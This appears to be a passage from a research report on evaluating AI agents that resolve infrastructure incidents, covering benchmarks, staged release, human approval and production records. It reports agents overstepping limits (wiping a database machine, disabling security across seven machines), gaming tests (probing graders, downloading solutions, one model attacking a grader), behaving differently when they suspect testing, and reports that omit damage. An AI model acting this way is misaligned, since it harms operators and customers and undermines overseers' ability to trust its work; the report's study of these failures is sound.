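Agents usually found the right approach quickly, with a median time of 3.3 minutes to the first correct action. In 55% of trials the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but only 59% of those trials (966 of 1,638) passed.

About half of the 672 that failed did so only on the outcome gate. The agent had stopped while a queue was still draining or a service was still restarting, or it had left a backlog or bad records that nobody was going to clear. Almost all the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent undid its own work. In 145 trials it moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time, and in 38 it fixed a connection pool and then raised the pool's size past its maximum.

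Although many agents stopped too early, agents that took longer to declare success did worse. Those that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. The pattern held within individual tasks, so harder tasks don't explain it. Waiting itself is unlikely to be harmful. An agent whose repair isn't working has a reason to wait, and many agents used the extra time to make more changes. Agents that made no further changes after a full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that made more.

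An operator can act on this without a better model. The software around the agent could block further changes after a repair, keep measuring under real traffic until the backlog clears, and let the agent act again only if the measurements stay bad. Google's AI Operator already waits for a set period after each repair.

Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only slightly with more reasoning, from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest. The interval for that gain runs from −4.8 to +13.8 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. The average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The pass rate rose 9.7 points on tasks with several faults but fell 3.1 points on those with a single fault. Muse Spark 1.3, which has six settings, was an exception, and its pass rate rose from 23% to 42%.

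### Unfinished work and side effects

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the immediate repair from the work an operator inherits afterwards. Its 12 tasks include restoring power to a physical server and recovering a damaged database. The researchers tested 18 combinations of agent software and model, with three attempts per task and full administrator rights. The models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K3, and several versions of Gemini and DeepSeek. Fable 5 did best, with a perfect score in 28 of 36 attempts.

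Across all combinations, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair lasted, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. These groups of checks come from different tasks, and only two tasks had cleanup checks, so the last figure is weak evidence about cleanup in general.

One of those two tasks recreates an incident at a university computing centre. After staff rebuilt a server, its new identity no longer matched the central registry, which blocked users' requests. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped without comparing the underlying keys. Others corrected the mismatch but made a neighbouring server unreachable. The strongest attempts usually passed 14 of 15 checks and left the incident marked as open. That would not bother users, but an engineer on the next shift might investigate a problem that no longer exists.

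An agent can also do damage while diagnosing. In the database task, recent changes were in a write-ahead log, a separate file that the database had not yet merged into its main file. Opening the database can trigger that merge and discard data needed for the recovery. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt made this mistake. The proof behind STRATUS's no-regression rule assumes that reading leaves a system unchanged. That is false for tools like this one, so agents should copy the evidence before they inspect it.

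Some agents also took destructive shortcuts. One wiped a database machine to force it to rejoin its cluster after a network fault. Others switched off a security system across seven machines because one of its profiles was in the way.

#### Repairs to databases

The gap between agents and people was widest in *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests repairs to live PostgreSQL databases. A repair counts as safe only if the database measurably recovers or the fault is gone, and the repair breaches no safety constraints. Human database administrators made safe repairs in 93.4% of the 106 scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

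The eight automated systems, including two database agents built on GPT-5.5, each ran every scenario once. Together they diagnosed 32.7% of the scenarios correctly and restored 19.6%, but they restored only 12.4% safely. This implies that more than a third of the working repairs broke a safety constraint. The share repaired safely fell from 19.6% on easy scenarios to 7.6% on hard ones.

Newer models may have narrowed the gap. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in November on 454 faults in live databases. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24 out of 100, and most of the others scored below 45. The two sets of results are not comparable, because the *DiagDBench* score combines database recovery with a model judge's marks for the agent's report. Zhao and colleagues also deliberately kept faults that a reference agent had found difficult. The judge marks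 operational safety from the agent's report, which is weaker evidence than checking the database itself.

Agents' reports can leave out the damage they caused. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open models tasks with hidden hazards, such as a request to free disk space on a database that also held a backup copy of the orders. At least a fifth of the harmful trials ended without a usable description of the damage, usually because the agent ran out of turns before it could write one. In separate tests on four relational databases, which used scripted mistakes instead of a model, the vendors' minimum backup procedures reversed every loss of protected records. Backups that the agent can't access can therefore limit this kind of harm even if the shop can't prevent it. Misleading or hostile text in telemetry and other data can also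 lead an agent to take a harmful action.

### The wrong action after the right diagnosis

Some repairs fail because the agent picks an unsuitable action despite understanding the fault. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, measured this on 302 incidents in one demonstration shop, with eight kinds of fault across six services. Given the logs, metrics and cluster state, a model had to name the faulty service and the kind of fault, then choose an action, a target and any details the action required. A plan was valid only if it matched an acceptable repair listed for that incident.

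The five models came from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families. With retrieval, which adds relevant reference material to a model's input, they named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. Even when they got both the service and the kind of fault right, 39.5% to 62.0% of their plans were invalid, depending on the model. Without retrieval, the invalid share was 59.1% to 75.3%.

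The models did well where a routine action works, such as restarting a crashed program or adding copies of an overloaded one. But all five scored zero on faults in DNS, the system that programs use to look up one another's network addresses, which made up 96 of the 302 incidents. Restarting the service doesn't fix the broken lookup, and a valid plan also has to name the connection that needs repair.

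A score of zero for every model suggests that the required format was part of the difficulty. Qi and colleagues also tried a fixed table that mapped each true diagnosis to an action. Its plans were valid 59.9% of the time, about the same as the best model's 60.5% after a correct diagnosis. Software that executes plans automatically can't use one that omits a required detail, but an engineer might fill in the gap.

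The researchers then carried out one Qwen model's plans on a live cluster. All 146 plans they had judged valid restored service. However, they counted a recovery only if they had already judged the plan valid, so the experiment can't show how many of the rejected plans would have worked.

### Vague instructions

An agent may also receive a request that doesn't say exactly what to change. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 kinds of operational task, such as deleting a crashed program or rolling back a test release, and wrote each one in 32 ways, for 2,208 prompts. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action and its target, and in whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or production system. The environment and the correct action stayed the same.

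Ji and colleagues tested three agents that worked without human approval: Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex with Codex-5.1-mini, and OpenCode with each of those models and with DeepSeek-v4. In runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong object or did more than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time. These errors occurred in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, because agents often asked a question or did nothing. Most of the models tested were small, so stronger ones might do better.

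How precisely the prompt named the target affected safety most. When the prompt named it exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were safe, compared with only 8.6% for the vaguest wording, such as "the old one". When the wording was vague, agents tended to pick a plausible candidate from what they could see. They were almost as willing to act when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when the risk was contained (65.5%). They also exceeded the necessary scope far more often on shared systems, in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control compared with 16.0% on release pipelines.

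The surrounding software affected how often an agent asked for clarification. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs under Codex but in 10.5% under OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run.

Alerts can be vague in the same way. "Checkout errors above limit" gives a symptom and a service, but not the release to undo. The shop could require its rollback tool to reject any request that doesn't specify the exact service and version, and give the agent an easy way to ask a person when either is unclear.

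### Agents that pass without making the repair

A test score means little if the agent can get it without doing the work. Gao and colleagues had a model judge review the agents' recorded commands and classified 27 of 16,511 as risky. In 22 of these, the agent probed the grading software. Most of these cases involved only listing the software's folders or looking for test files, but one agent ran the grading script and read the reward files, and another downloaded the published solution twice. The true number could be higher, since the logs were incomplete and the judge may have missed cases.

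A more serious breach occurred in an early version of *Incident-Arena*, which left out part of the instructions for submitting a repair. Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading program and ran its own code there. The team attributes this to a badly built environment and says that agents were more likely to misbehave when a task was impossible. Operators who build tests should therefore keep the grader out of the agent's reach and confirm that each task has a solution. Even without attacking the grader, an agent can make a temporary fix because it expects that fix to pass the check.

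#### Judges that disagree

It is hard to say how often agents try to cheat, because the models used to detect it disagreed. The team had four models review the 3,000 trials for signs of cheating, and all four scored the same 2,272. GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3% of these as at least suspicious, Gemini 3.8 Flash 28.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 20.2% and Claude Opus 5 15.0%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.12 to 0.67 between pairs of models. The missing trials could also skew these rates, since Opus 5.5 refused to review 696 of them.

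When Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra judged whether agents had cheated, their verdicts agreed little beyond chance (kappa of 0.20), but they ranked the trials in much the same order (correlation of 0.85). They differed mainly in how suspicious a trial had to look before they called it cheating. The cheating rate reported by a single judge is therefore nearly meaningless, but the judge's ranking can help people decide which trials to read first. Judging an agent's intentions also seems harder than judging its diagnosis, where SREGym's model judge nearly always agreed with a human expert.

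#### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. *Incident-Arena* cites 2025 work by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use. This means that, given one test and one real case, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Today's models are probably better at this.

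To give the agent fewer clues that it was being tested, the team removed formatting and AI-sounding phrasing from the task instructions and told the agent only what it needed to know. The team gives no figures for how often agents suspected a test anyway. If an agent takes more care when it suspects a test, its safety score would overstate how carefully it works in production. The shop can look for this difference only by comparing the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on live incidents.

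## Staged release into production: shadow running, human approval and controlled trials

Replay and fault injection do not establish how an agent will perform on live incidents, where faults are new, data may be missing and engineers are working at the same time. An operator can find out by releasing the agent in stages. The agent first runs in shadow mode, then gives advice, then acts with human approval, and finally acts alone on a few types of incident.

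### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent receives live alerts and reads live telemetry, but nobody carries out its proposals. During the checkout failure, the shop's agent might propose a rollback at 14:10, while the on-call engineer, who can't see the proposal, decides on the same rollback at 14:25. The shop can compare the two actions and their times. For this comparison, it would need records of which action restored service, similar to the confirmations Google's on-call engineers already give. Over a month, the shop can also count how often the agent would have acted on a false alarm, handed over to a person, or lacked access to the data it needed.

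Unlike a replay of an old or public incident, a live incident can't have been in the model's training data. But the engineer's work can leak into what the agent reads. If the agent is still investigating when the engineer rolls back, it will see the errors stop and can infer the answer. The shop should score only what the agent proposed before anyone intervened, and block the agent's access to the incident chat.

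Like replay, shadow running doesn't show what the agent's own repair would have done. Suppose engineers resolve 100 incidents and the agent proposes the same action in 70 of them. In the other 30, its proposal might have worked just as well, done nothing or taken down another service. Its success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 70% to 100%, and there is no estimate of the harm it would have caused. Shadow running also doesn't test whether the agent can recover from a failed repair, even though STRATUS relied on undoing and retrying for most of the problems it solved on AIOpsLab.

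### Read-only advice

At the next stage, the on-call engineer sees what the agent found. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe AI Alert, a read-only system at Google that intercepts an alert before it reaches a person. It has about two minutes to collect recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents, and it links each finding to the source data so the engineer can check it. A companion tool, Incident Hypothesis, suggests one likely cause and how to verify it.

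The operator can now measure whether the advice shortens incidents. But agreement between the agent and the engineer becomes weaker evidence, because the engineer has seen the agent's answer before choosing. Engineers also correct advice as they use it. If the agent suggests rolling back checkout but names the wrong version, the engineer may pick the right one without noting the error, and the records will show a successful repair.

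Advice can also make people less likely to notice what the agent missed. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid in place of one's own checks. The essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues. Participants with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, compared with 3% for those without one. Monitoring a simulated cockpit differs from diagnosing an outage, so the effect may be smaller or larger for on-call engineers.

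### Action after approval

Once the agent can carry out repairs that a person has approved, the operator can see what those repairs do, including whether the fault comes back, but not what the rejected proposals would have done. Repair times include the wait for someone to read the proposal, so they understate how fast the agent could be.

#### Azure's modes and defaults

Microsoft builds these stages into Azure SRE Agent, its agent for cloud customers. A new agent has read-only access, and Microsoft recommends granting write access to a single resource first. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft also mentions a ReadOnly mode for agents that only monitor, although the current *run modes* page lists only Review and Autonomous.

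The defaults have become more permissive. In early documentation, Microsoft required approval for any action the agent took on a customer's behalf. Later, teams could choose a mode for each incident response plan, a rule that matches incidents by features such as severity and affected service and determines how the agent handles them. The two most recent versions of the Microsoft page differ in what happens when a team changes nothing:

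| Setting | Earlier default | Current default |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agent | Review, as an upper limit | Review, as a fallback |
| Incident response plan | Review | Autonomous |
| Scheduled task | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Microsoft previously let a plan run in Autonomous mode only if someone had also raised the limit for the whole agent. The agent-wide setting now applies only when a plan has no mode of its own. Microsoft still recommends Review mode for production incidents, but new plans don't default to it. An agent without write access still asks for temporary permission, even in Autonomous mode.

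In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent sends emails and Teams messages and queries outside data sources without approval, so a team that wants to control those actions has to add its own checks. In every mode, the agent refuses to run commands that delete resources.

Microsoft illustrates Review mode with an alert at 3:47 a.m. about high memory use. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing for two hours, that there were no recent deployments, and that a restart fixed a similar problem before. It proposes another restart, the engineer approves, memory use falls from 94% to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved. But a problem that comes back after a restart may well be a memory leak, which another restart won't fix. The engineer only has to decide whether to restart, and at that hour has little reason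 to look for a leak.

#### AWS's pull requests

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, demonstrates a different handover, in which a person approves a code change. AWS DevOps Agent investigates the incident and writes a repair plan. Software passes the plan to Kiro CLI, a programming agent, which edits the application or the template that describes its infrastructure. Kiro works on a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the main version. A developer reviews the request, and merging it starts the usual deployment.

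Kiro's instructions limit each repair to three files and forbid new files, new dependencies and deletions. They also forbid edits to the deployment software and to the instructions themselves, and any change at all if the plan is ambiguous. Ordinary code then checks how many files were changed, whether any of them are protected and whether their syntax is valid. None of these checks shows that the repair works, so the developer has to judge that.

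A pull request gives a reviewer more information than a restart button does, because it shows every changed line and the agent's reasons. The team can also reverse the edit later by restoring the old code. However, building and deploying a new version of checkout takes longer than rolling back to an existing one, so the shop would do better to roll back first and then use a pull request to fix the root cause.

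### Whether approvers catch mistakes

A high approval rate is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. They may be clicking without reading, or nearly all the requests may be harmless. To find out which, someone has to plant a bad request and see whether users approve it.

Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request was changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after they had answered 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier,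 a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone. A tired reviewer therefore adds little protection as a second check after a good classifier.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. An engineer whose payment page is down might read approval requests more carefully, or approve them faster to end the outage. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Anthropic did not assign these users to a mode at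 random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 running programs and delete training jobs that occupied hundreds of processors. Even so, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

#### How approval changes with experience

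People grant agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

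That strategy suits programming, where a task can run for many minutes and a bad edit is usually easy to reverse. It suits repairs less well, because restarting a service or diverting traffic can take effect within seconds, before an engineer has time to interrupt. Anthropic warns that many of its strongest findings come from programming and may not hold elsewhere.

Code review shows a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from programming agents, using 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose the most tended to cut their comments the most.

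The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality, but they found that pull requests stayed about the same size and that approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period. They think habituation under a growing workload best explains the pattern. Reviews also arrived later, after a median of 13.5 hours compared with 3.9 earlier, though most of that was probably time in a queue.

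All of this evidence comes from coding. Neither Anthropic nor Yu and colleagues tested people during an outage, so how time pressure affects the approval of repairs is an open question.

#### What an operator can do about it

Microsoft advises teams to observe the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. This is risky if approvers miss most mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent makes 40 proposals and four are wrong. If engineers catch 13.6% of wrong proposals, the chance that they approve all four is 0.864⁴, or about 56%. An agent that is wrong one time in ten would then have a perfect approval record. The shop should therefore track whether services recover and stay healthy, as well as how often engineers approve the agent's proposals.

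The shop could also test its approvers as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a wrong proposal that does nothing if approved. Asking approvers to make fewer, larger decisions may help too. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users probably rejected plans because they preferred another design, so the difference doesn't prove that people spot danger better in a plan. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person.

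Adding approvers from outside the team is unlikely to help. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found that approval by outside change boards delayed releases without lowering the share of changes that failed.

Approvers also need to know enough to disagree with the agent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people to monitor a system while taking away the practice they need to step in. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, however, call it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills artificially when engineers should be designing guardrails and test data. But Google also relies on engineers to approve AI Operator's critical actions, and they can't judge a traffic drain well if they have stopped learning what one does. Engineers could keep that knowledge by practising regularly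 on a test system.

### Unattended action for a few incident types

At the last stage, the agent acts without human approval, but only on incidents the operator has chosen. Google's AI Operator acts alone on minor incidents and needs approval for critical operations. On Azure, a team could set its response plan for a slow search service to Autonomous mode and keep every plan that touches payments in Review mode. The team can also switch a plan off without deleting it, for example during maintenance.

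Microsoft's guidance conflicts on which incidents an agent should handle autonomously. Its *run modes* page recommends Review for production incidents, while *Incident Response Plans* suggests Autonomous mode for the most severe outages and Review for lesser alerts. The argument for Autonomous mode in severe outages is that minutes matter most then, but a wrong action also does the most damage. Severe incidents are also rare, so the operator has the least evidence about how the agent handles them. Google's order starts with minor incidents, which lets the operator collect evidence where mistakes do less damage.

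The operator now sees the agent's speed and mistakes without a person filtering them, but can't see how the same incidents would have gone with an engineer in charge. If the agent resolves search problems in eight minutes on average, and engineers used to take twelve, the agent may be faster or this year's incidents may be easier. A clean record is also weak evidence that the agent won't cause rare harm, because it may not yet have handled the kind of incident in which it would.

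### Canary release of a new agent version

Software teams usually send a small share of traffic to a new version first, which is called a canary release. This quickly exposes a faulty version of a checkout service, for example. If the canary handles 1,000 requests a minute and fails on 2% of them, its operators see about 20 errors in the first minute.

The same method works for an agent, but slowly, because there are far fewer incidents than requests. Suppose the shop has 100 incidents a month and sends a tenth of them to version 8 of its agent. If version 8 does harm in 2% of incidents, the chance of seeing harm at least once in the first ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. After a year and 120 incidents, the chance is about 91%. Testing version 8 on a particular type of incident takes longer still. If one incident in twenty involves a database, version 8 will get one about every two months.

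The shop can learn faster by letting version 8 shadow version 7 on all 100 incidents. Engineers then need to examine only the incidents where the two versions propose different actions, and they can rehearse rare types through replay and fault injection. The shop still needs the canary to see what version 8's repairs do. The canary should probably begin with services where a mistake would affect few customers, although a good record there would be weaker evidence of how version 8 would perform on checkout.

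Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect ordinary canary releases to become a bottleneck as AI speeds up code changes, and propose automated checks that assess a release's health faster. These checks help when data is plentiful, but a new version of an incident-resolving agent may still have to wait until enough incidents have occurred to assess it.

### Randomised trials

An operator can find out whether an agent helps by running an A/B test that randomly assigns each incident to the agent or to the usual treatment.

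Google tested Incident Hypothesis in this way, and its suggested causes reduced the mean time to mitigate by 10%. The on-call engineer still chose and carried out the repair, so the trial measured the value of the advice. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report the number of incidents or a margin of error.

They also report a reduction of roughly 44% from Investigation Dashboards, which gather the relevant evidence for each incident and run automatic checks written by product teams. They describe no trial behind this figure, and it covers only "supported incidents". Teams may have written checks mainly for familiar problems that were already quick to fix, or repair times may have been falling for other reasons. The 10% figure is much better evidence of cause and effect, and comparing the two figures doesn't show that dashboards help more than hypotheses.

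#### How many incidents a trial needs

Repair times vary enormously, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect. Because a few incidents last far longer than the rest, statisticians often compare the logarithms of the times. For two groups of equal size, the number of incidents needed in each is

*n* = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the log times, and *δ* is the difference to be detected, also in logs. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so a treatment with no effect would produce a false positive 5% of the time. The value 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size *δ*.

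As an illustration, take *σ* = 1.2. If a typical incident lasts 30 minutes, about two-thirds of incidents would then last between 9 and 100 minutes. For a 10% cut, *δ* is the logarithm of 0.9, or −0.105, and *n* comes to about 2,000. Larger effects need far fewer incidents:

| Cut in typical repair time | Incidents per group | Time needed at 100 incidents a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,000 | over 3 years |
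| 20% | about 450 | 9 months |
| 30% | about 180 | under 4 months |
| 44% | about 70 | 6 weeks |

Google has enough incidents to detect a 10% effect, but the shop does not. A randomised trial could easily confirm an effect as large as 44%, so a vendor that promises such an effect could reasonably offer its customers the chance to run a trial. Rare harm is harder to detect. With the same significance level and power, a trial would need about 2,300 incidents per group to detect a rise in harmful repairs from 1% to 2% of incidents.

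#### Narya's trials of repairs

Microsoft went further and randomised the repairs themselves, years before it sold an incident-resolving agent. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that uses no language model and predicts which of Azure's physical machines are about to fail. Each machine runs several virtual machines, which customers rent. When Narya predicts a failure, it might move the virtual machines elsewhere, stop placing new ones on that machine, restart the physical machine's operating system, or do nothing.

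For each type of predicted failure, Narya assigned machines at random to different actions and counted the interruptions that customers suffered. The design dealt with several problems that a trial of agents would share:

- **Repeat failures.** A machine often triggers the same warning twice. Narya always gave it the same action within an experiment, because otherwise the effects of the first action would mix with those of the second.
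- **Slow actions.** Counting began when Narya chose an action. Had it begun when the action started, slow actions would have looked better, because interruptions during the delay would not have counted against them.
- **False predictions.** About a fifth of the predictions were wrong. Where an experiment included a group that received no action, it could show whether intervening helped at all.
- **Safety.** Engineers ruled out certain actions for certain failures and limited how many machines could be out of use at once.

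Levy and colleagues estimate that Narya reduced interruptions by 26% in March 2020, compared with the fixed rules it replaced. Choosing the best tested action every time would have reduced them by 35%. The trials took between 12 and 140 days to produce a winner, with a median of 29.5. Two produced none, and three were still running.

Engineers' expectations were often wrong. After one kind of disk error, 85% of machines failed within a week, so engineers felt certain that moving the virtual machines away would help. At first it made no significant difference, because most disks were already too damaged for the move to work. It proved better than doing nothing only after several months, mainly because it kept new customers off the failing machines. Engineers then tried restarting the operating system for the same error, which had done well in a few offline tests, but none of the 51 attempts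 in production succeeded because the machines didn't meet the conditions for a restart.

Results can also go out of date. For another kind of disk problem, doing nothing looked slightly better in January, but moving the virtual machines became consistently better in late March. Levy and colleagues never found out what had changed. For such cases, Narya can use a multi-armed bandit, a method that assigns more machines to promising actions while the experiment is running. It still assigns the others a small share, typically 5–10%, so that it can detect when one of them improves. From logged data, Levy and colleagues estimate that bandits would have caused 14.4% fewer interruptions than ordinary A/B tests over two months.

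They could make that estimate because Narya records the probability with which it chose each action. If it restarts one machine in five, each restarted machine can count as five in a later estimate of what restarting all of them would have done. Ordinary incident logs lack these probabilities.

#### From machines to incidents

Narya had unusual advantages because Azure has a huge number of similar machines, a short list of possible actions and one outcome to count. *Deoxys* (2024), a later paper on repairing unhealthy cloud machines, argues that large-scale A/B tests may not be feasible even in that setting. It also warns that systems which learn by trying things in production can make performance worse while they explore. In *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Microsoft credits a successor that builds on Narya with cutting reboots by a further 36% or more.

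An incident-resolving agent faces more varied faults, and often the evidence clearly favours one repair. If the shop chose at random between a rollback and a restart during the checkout failure, it would knowingly give some customers the worse treatment. It could reasonably randomise when its engineers disagree, for example about whether to restart a slow search service or add copies of it. It could also follow Google and randomise only whether the engineer sees the agent's advice, so that the engineer still decides every repair.

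## What operators report from agents in production

Few organisations have enough incidents for a randomised trial, so most accounts of agents in production rely on the operator's own records. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that repairs Microsoft's Azure network, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues give a few facts about AI Operator's record at Google. *KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an agent that diagnoses failures at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) gives figures for two more agents, XiHe and DualLane. It is a mapping study, which sorts a field's papers by topic and strength of evidence.

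| Agent | Where it works | Period | Incidents counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure network agent | Microsoft | "Multiple months" | Not given | Resolves over 90% of well-understood failures alone |
| AI Operator | Google | Not given | "Thousands" | No success rate |
| KRCA | Kuaishou | October 2025 to March 2026 | 483 | Right service and type of failure in 82% |
| XiHe | A global cloud network | 12 months | Over 3,000 | 25.8% less time to find the root cause |
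| DualLane | Alibaba Cloud | Over a year | Not given | 7.1% agent-induced errors |

The agents at Microsoft and Google carry out repairs, while KRCA and XiHe look for causes and leave the repair to engineers.

### Microsoft's network agent

The Azure system divides the work on an incident among four agents. An intake agent classifies the incident and decides whether the system can handle it alone. A planning agent chooses a repair and sets conditions for success and for giving up. An execution agent carries out the plan, and a verification agent checks the result, watches for the problem to return and rolls the change back if the check fails. The plans come from playbooks, which are runbooks that software can follow. The system writes each playbook by recording how engineers resolve a type of incident, extracting the steps their fixes share and testing the procedure against past incidents.

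Malik, who works at Azure Networking, reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents with "well-understood failure modes" without human help. For all the incident types the system supports, Malik claims only that it resolves "the majority", and gives no figure for Azure's network incidents as a whole. Malik acknowledges that the system covers only some types of incident, and that engineers still handle failures that are new, rare or extend beyond the network.

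Repairs also became about 100 times faster, going from hours to minutes. Some of the original hours may have been time in a queue, because engineers can postpone fixing a routine fault if spare equipment is carrying the traffic.

In less than 5% of cases, the system acted when no action was needed. This figure excludes cases in which a device was faulty but the system chose the wrong repair, so the share of mistaken actions could be higher. Malik's own criteria for giving an agent more authority include both kinds of mistake.

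According to Malik, none of the needless actions had an effect that customers could see. The paper doesn't give the number of repairs, so it is hard to judge how reassuring this is. By the rule of thumb for runs without a failure, 300 harmless repairs would be compatible with a true harm rate of up to 1%, and 30,000 with a rate of up to 0.01%. Mistakes are also less likely to cause harm in this network because the system checks that other devices can carry the load before it takes one out of service. Customers may never notice a needless restart there, whereas a needless restart of the shop's only payment database would stop sales.

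Malik also reports "zero critical incidents", but explains that this means no potentially harmful action reached production without appropriate verification. That shows the checks ran every time, but they could still have missed some bad actions.

### AI Operator's record

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has "successfully run across thousands of incidents". This could mean that it resolved them or only that it completed its investigations, including those it handed over to a person. The paper doesn't give the number of minor incidents, in which AI Operator acts alone, or the number that needed an engineer's approval. It also doesn't give rates of success, reversal or harm.

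Google could probably calculate these rates, because it stores a full record of every run. Papapanagiotou and colleagues show one run in which AI Operator diagnosed the wrong cause and failed to restore service. This is more candid than most such accounts, but a single example can't establish how often this happens.

The paper gives few other figures, but it reports that automatic anomaly detection in Google's Investigation Dashboards increased the number of findings by 195%. This figure measures activity, and more findings help an engineer only if they are relevant. Datadog's experience shows that irrelevant signals can also mislead an agent.

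### KRCA at Kuaishou

Kuaishou runs over 200,000 services, and a single failure can involve more than 10,000 of them. KRCA therefore narrows the search before a language model does any reasoning. It starts from the type of request that set off the alert and follows the calls from service to service. At each step, it checks whether the called service's errors rise and fall with the caller's, or whether its unusual delays could explain the caller's delays, and it drops the paths that score low. For each of the three services that remain, KRCA sorts the abnormal metrics into four groups (outside pressure, internal resources, dependencies and the service's own performance) and links them according to a standard pattern of cause and effect. A main agent then sends specialised agents, such as those for traffic and processors, to check those links.

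Jiang and colleagues tested KRCA on 300 past failures, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the main agent. KRCA's first answer named the right service in 88% of cases and the right type of failure in 79%. RCA-Agent, the agent published with OpenRCA, scored 57% and 47% with the same main model, tools and past cases. With a weaker main model, MiniMax-M2.7, KRCA named the right service in 70% of cases. When the researchers replaced KRCA's first narrowing step with a cruder search, its accuracy at naming the service fell from 88% to 64%. Much of KRCA's accuracy therefore comes from the software around the model.

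In production, KRCA got both the service and the type of failure right in 82% of 483 emergency incidents, which is surprisingly high given its test results. In the test, it got the service right in 88% of cases and the type in 79%, so it can't have got both right in more than 79%. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, it would have got both right in about 70%.

There are several possible reasons for the better result in production:

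- **Milder incidents.** The 483 include incidents that engineers contained before they became full failures.
- **Memory.** In production, KRCA stores what it learned from each resolved alert and can recognise a repeat. For the test, the researchers removed alerts related to failures from its memory.
- **Labels.** A separate team of five engineers labelled the test cases. In production, the answers came from the postmortems of the engineers responsible, who receive KRCA's report during the incident and may have adopted its conclusion.

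Chance may also have contributed, since the 95% interval for the production figure runs from about 79% to 85%.

KRCA analyses more than 2,000 alerts a day, which would come to more than 350,000 over six months, but its accuracy is known only for the 483 incidents. These are all "system-related" incidents. The examples given are abnormal traffic, overloaded processors, slow databases and failed dependencies, and do not include a faulty release like the shop's. Most of KRCA's wrong diagnoses occurred because a key service lacked the telemetry needed to continue the search, or because several services failed at once, which also caused agents to fail in SRE-Marathon.

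#### What the time saving means

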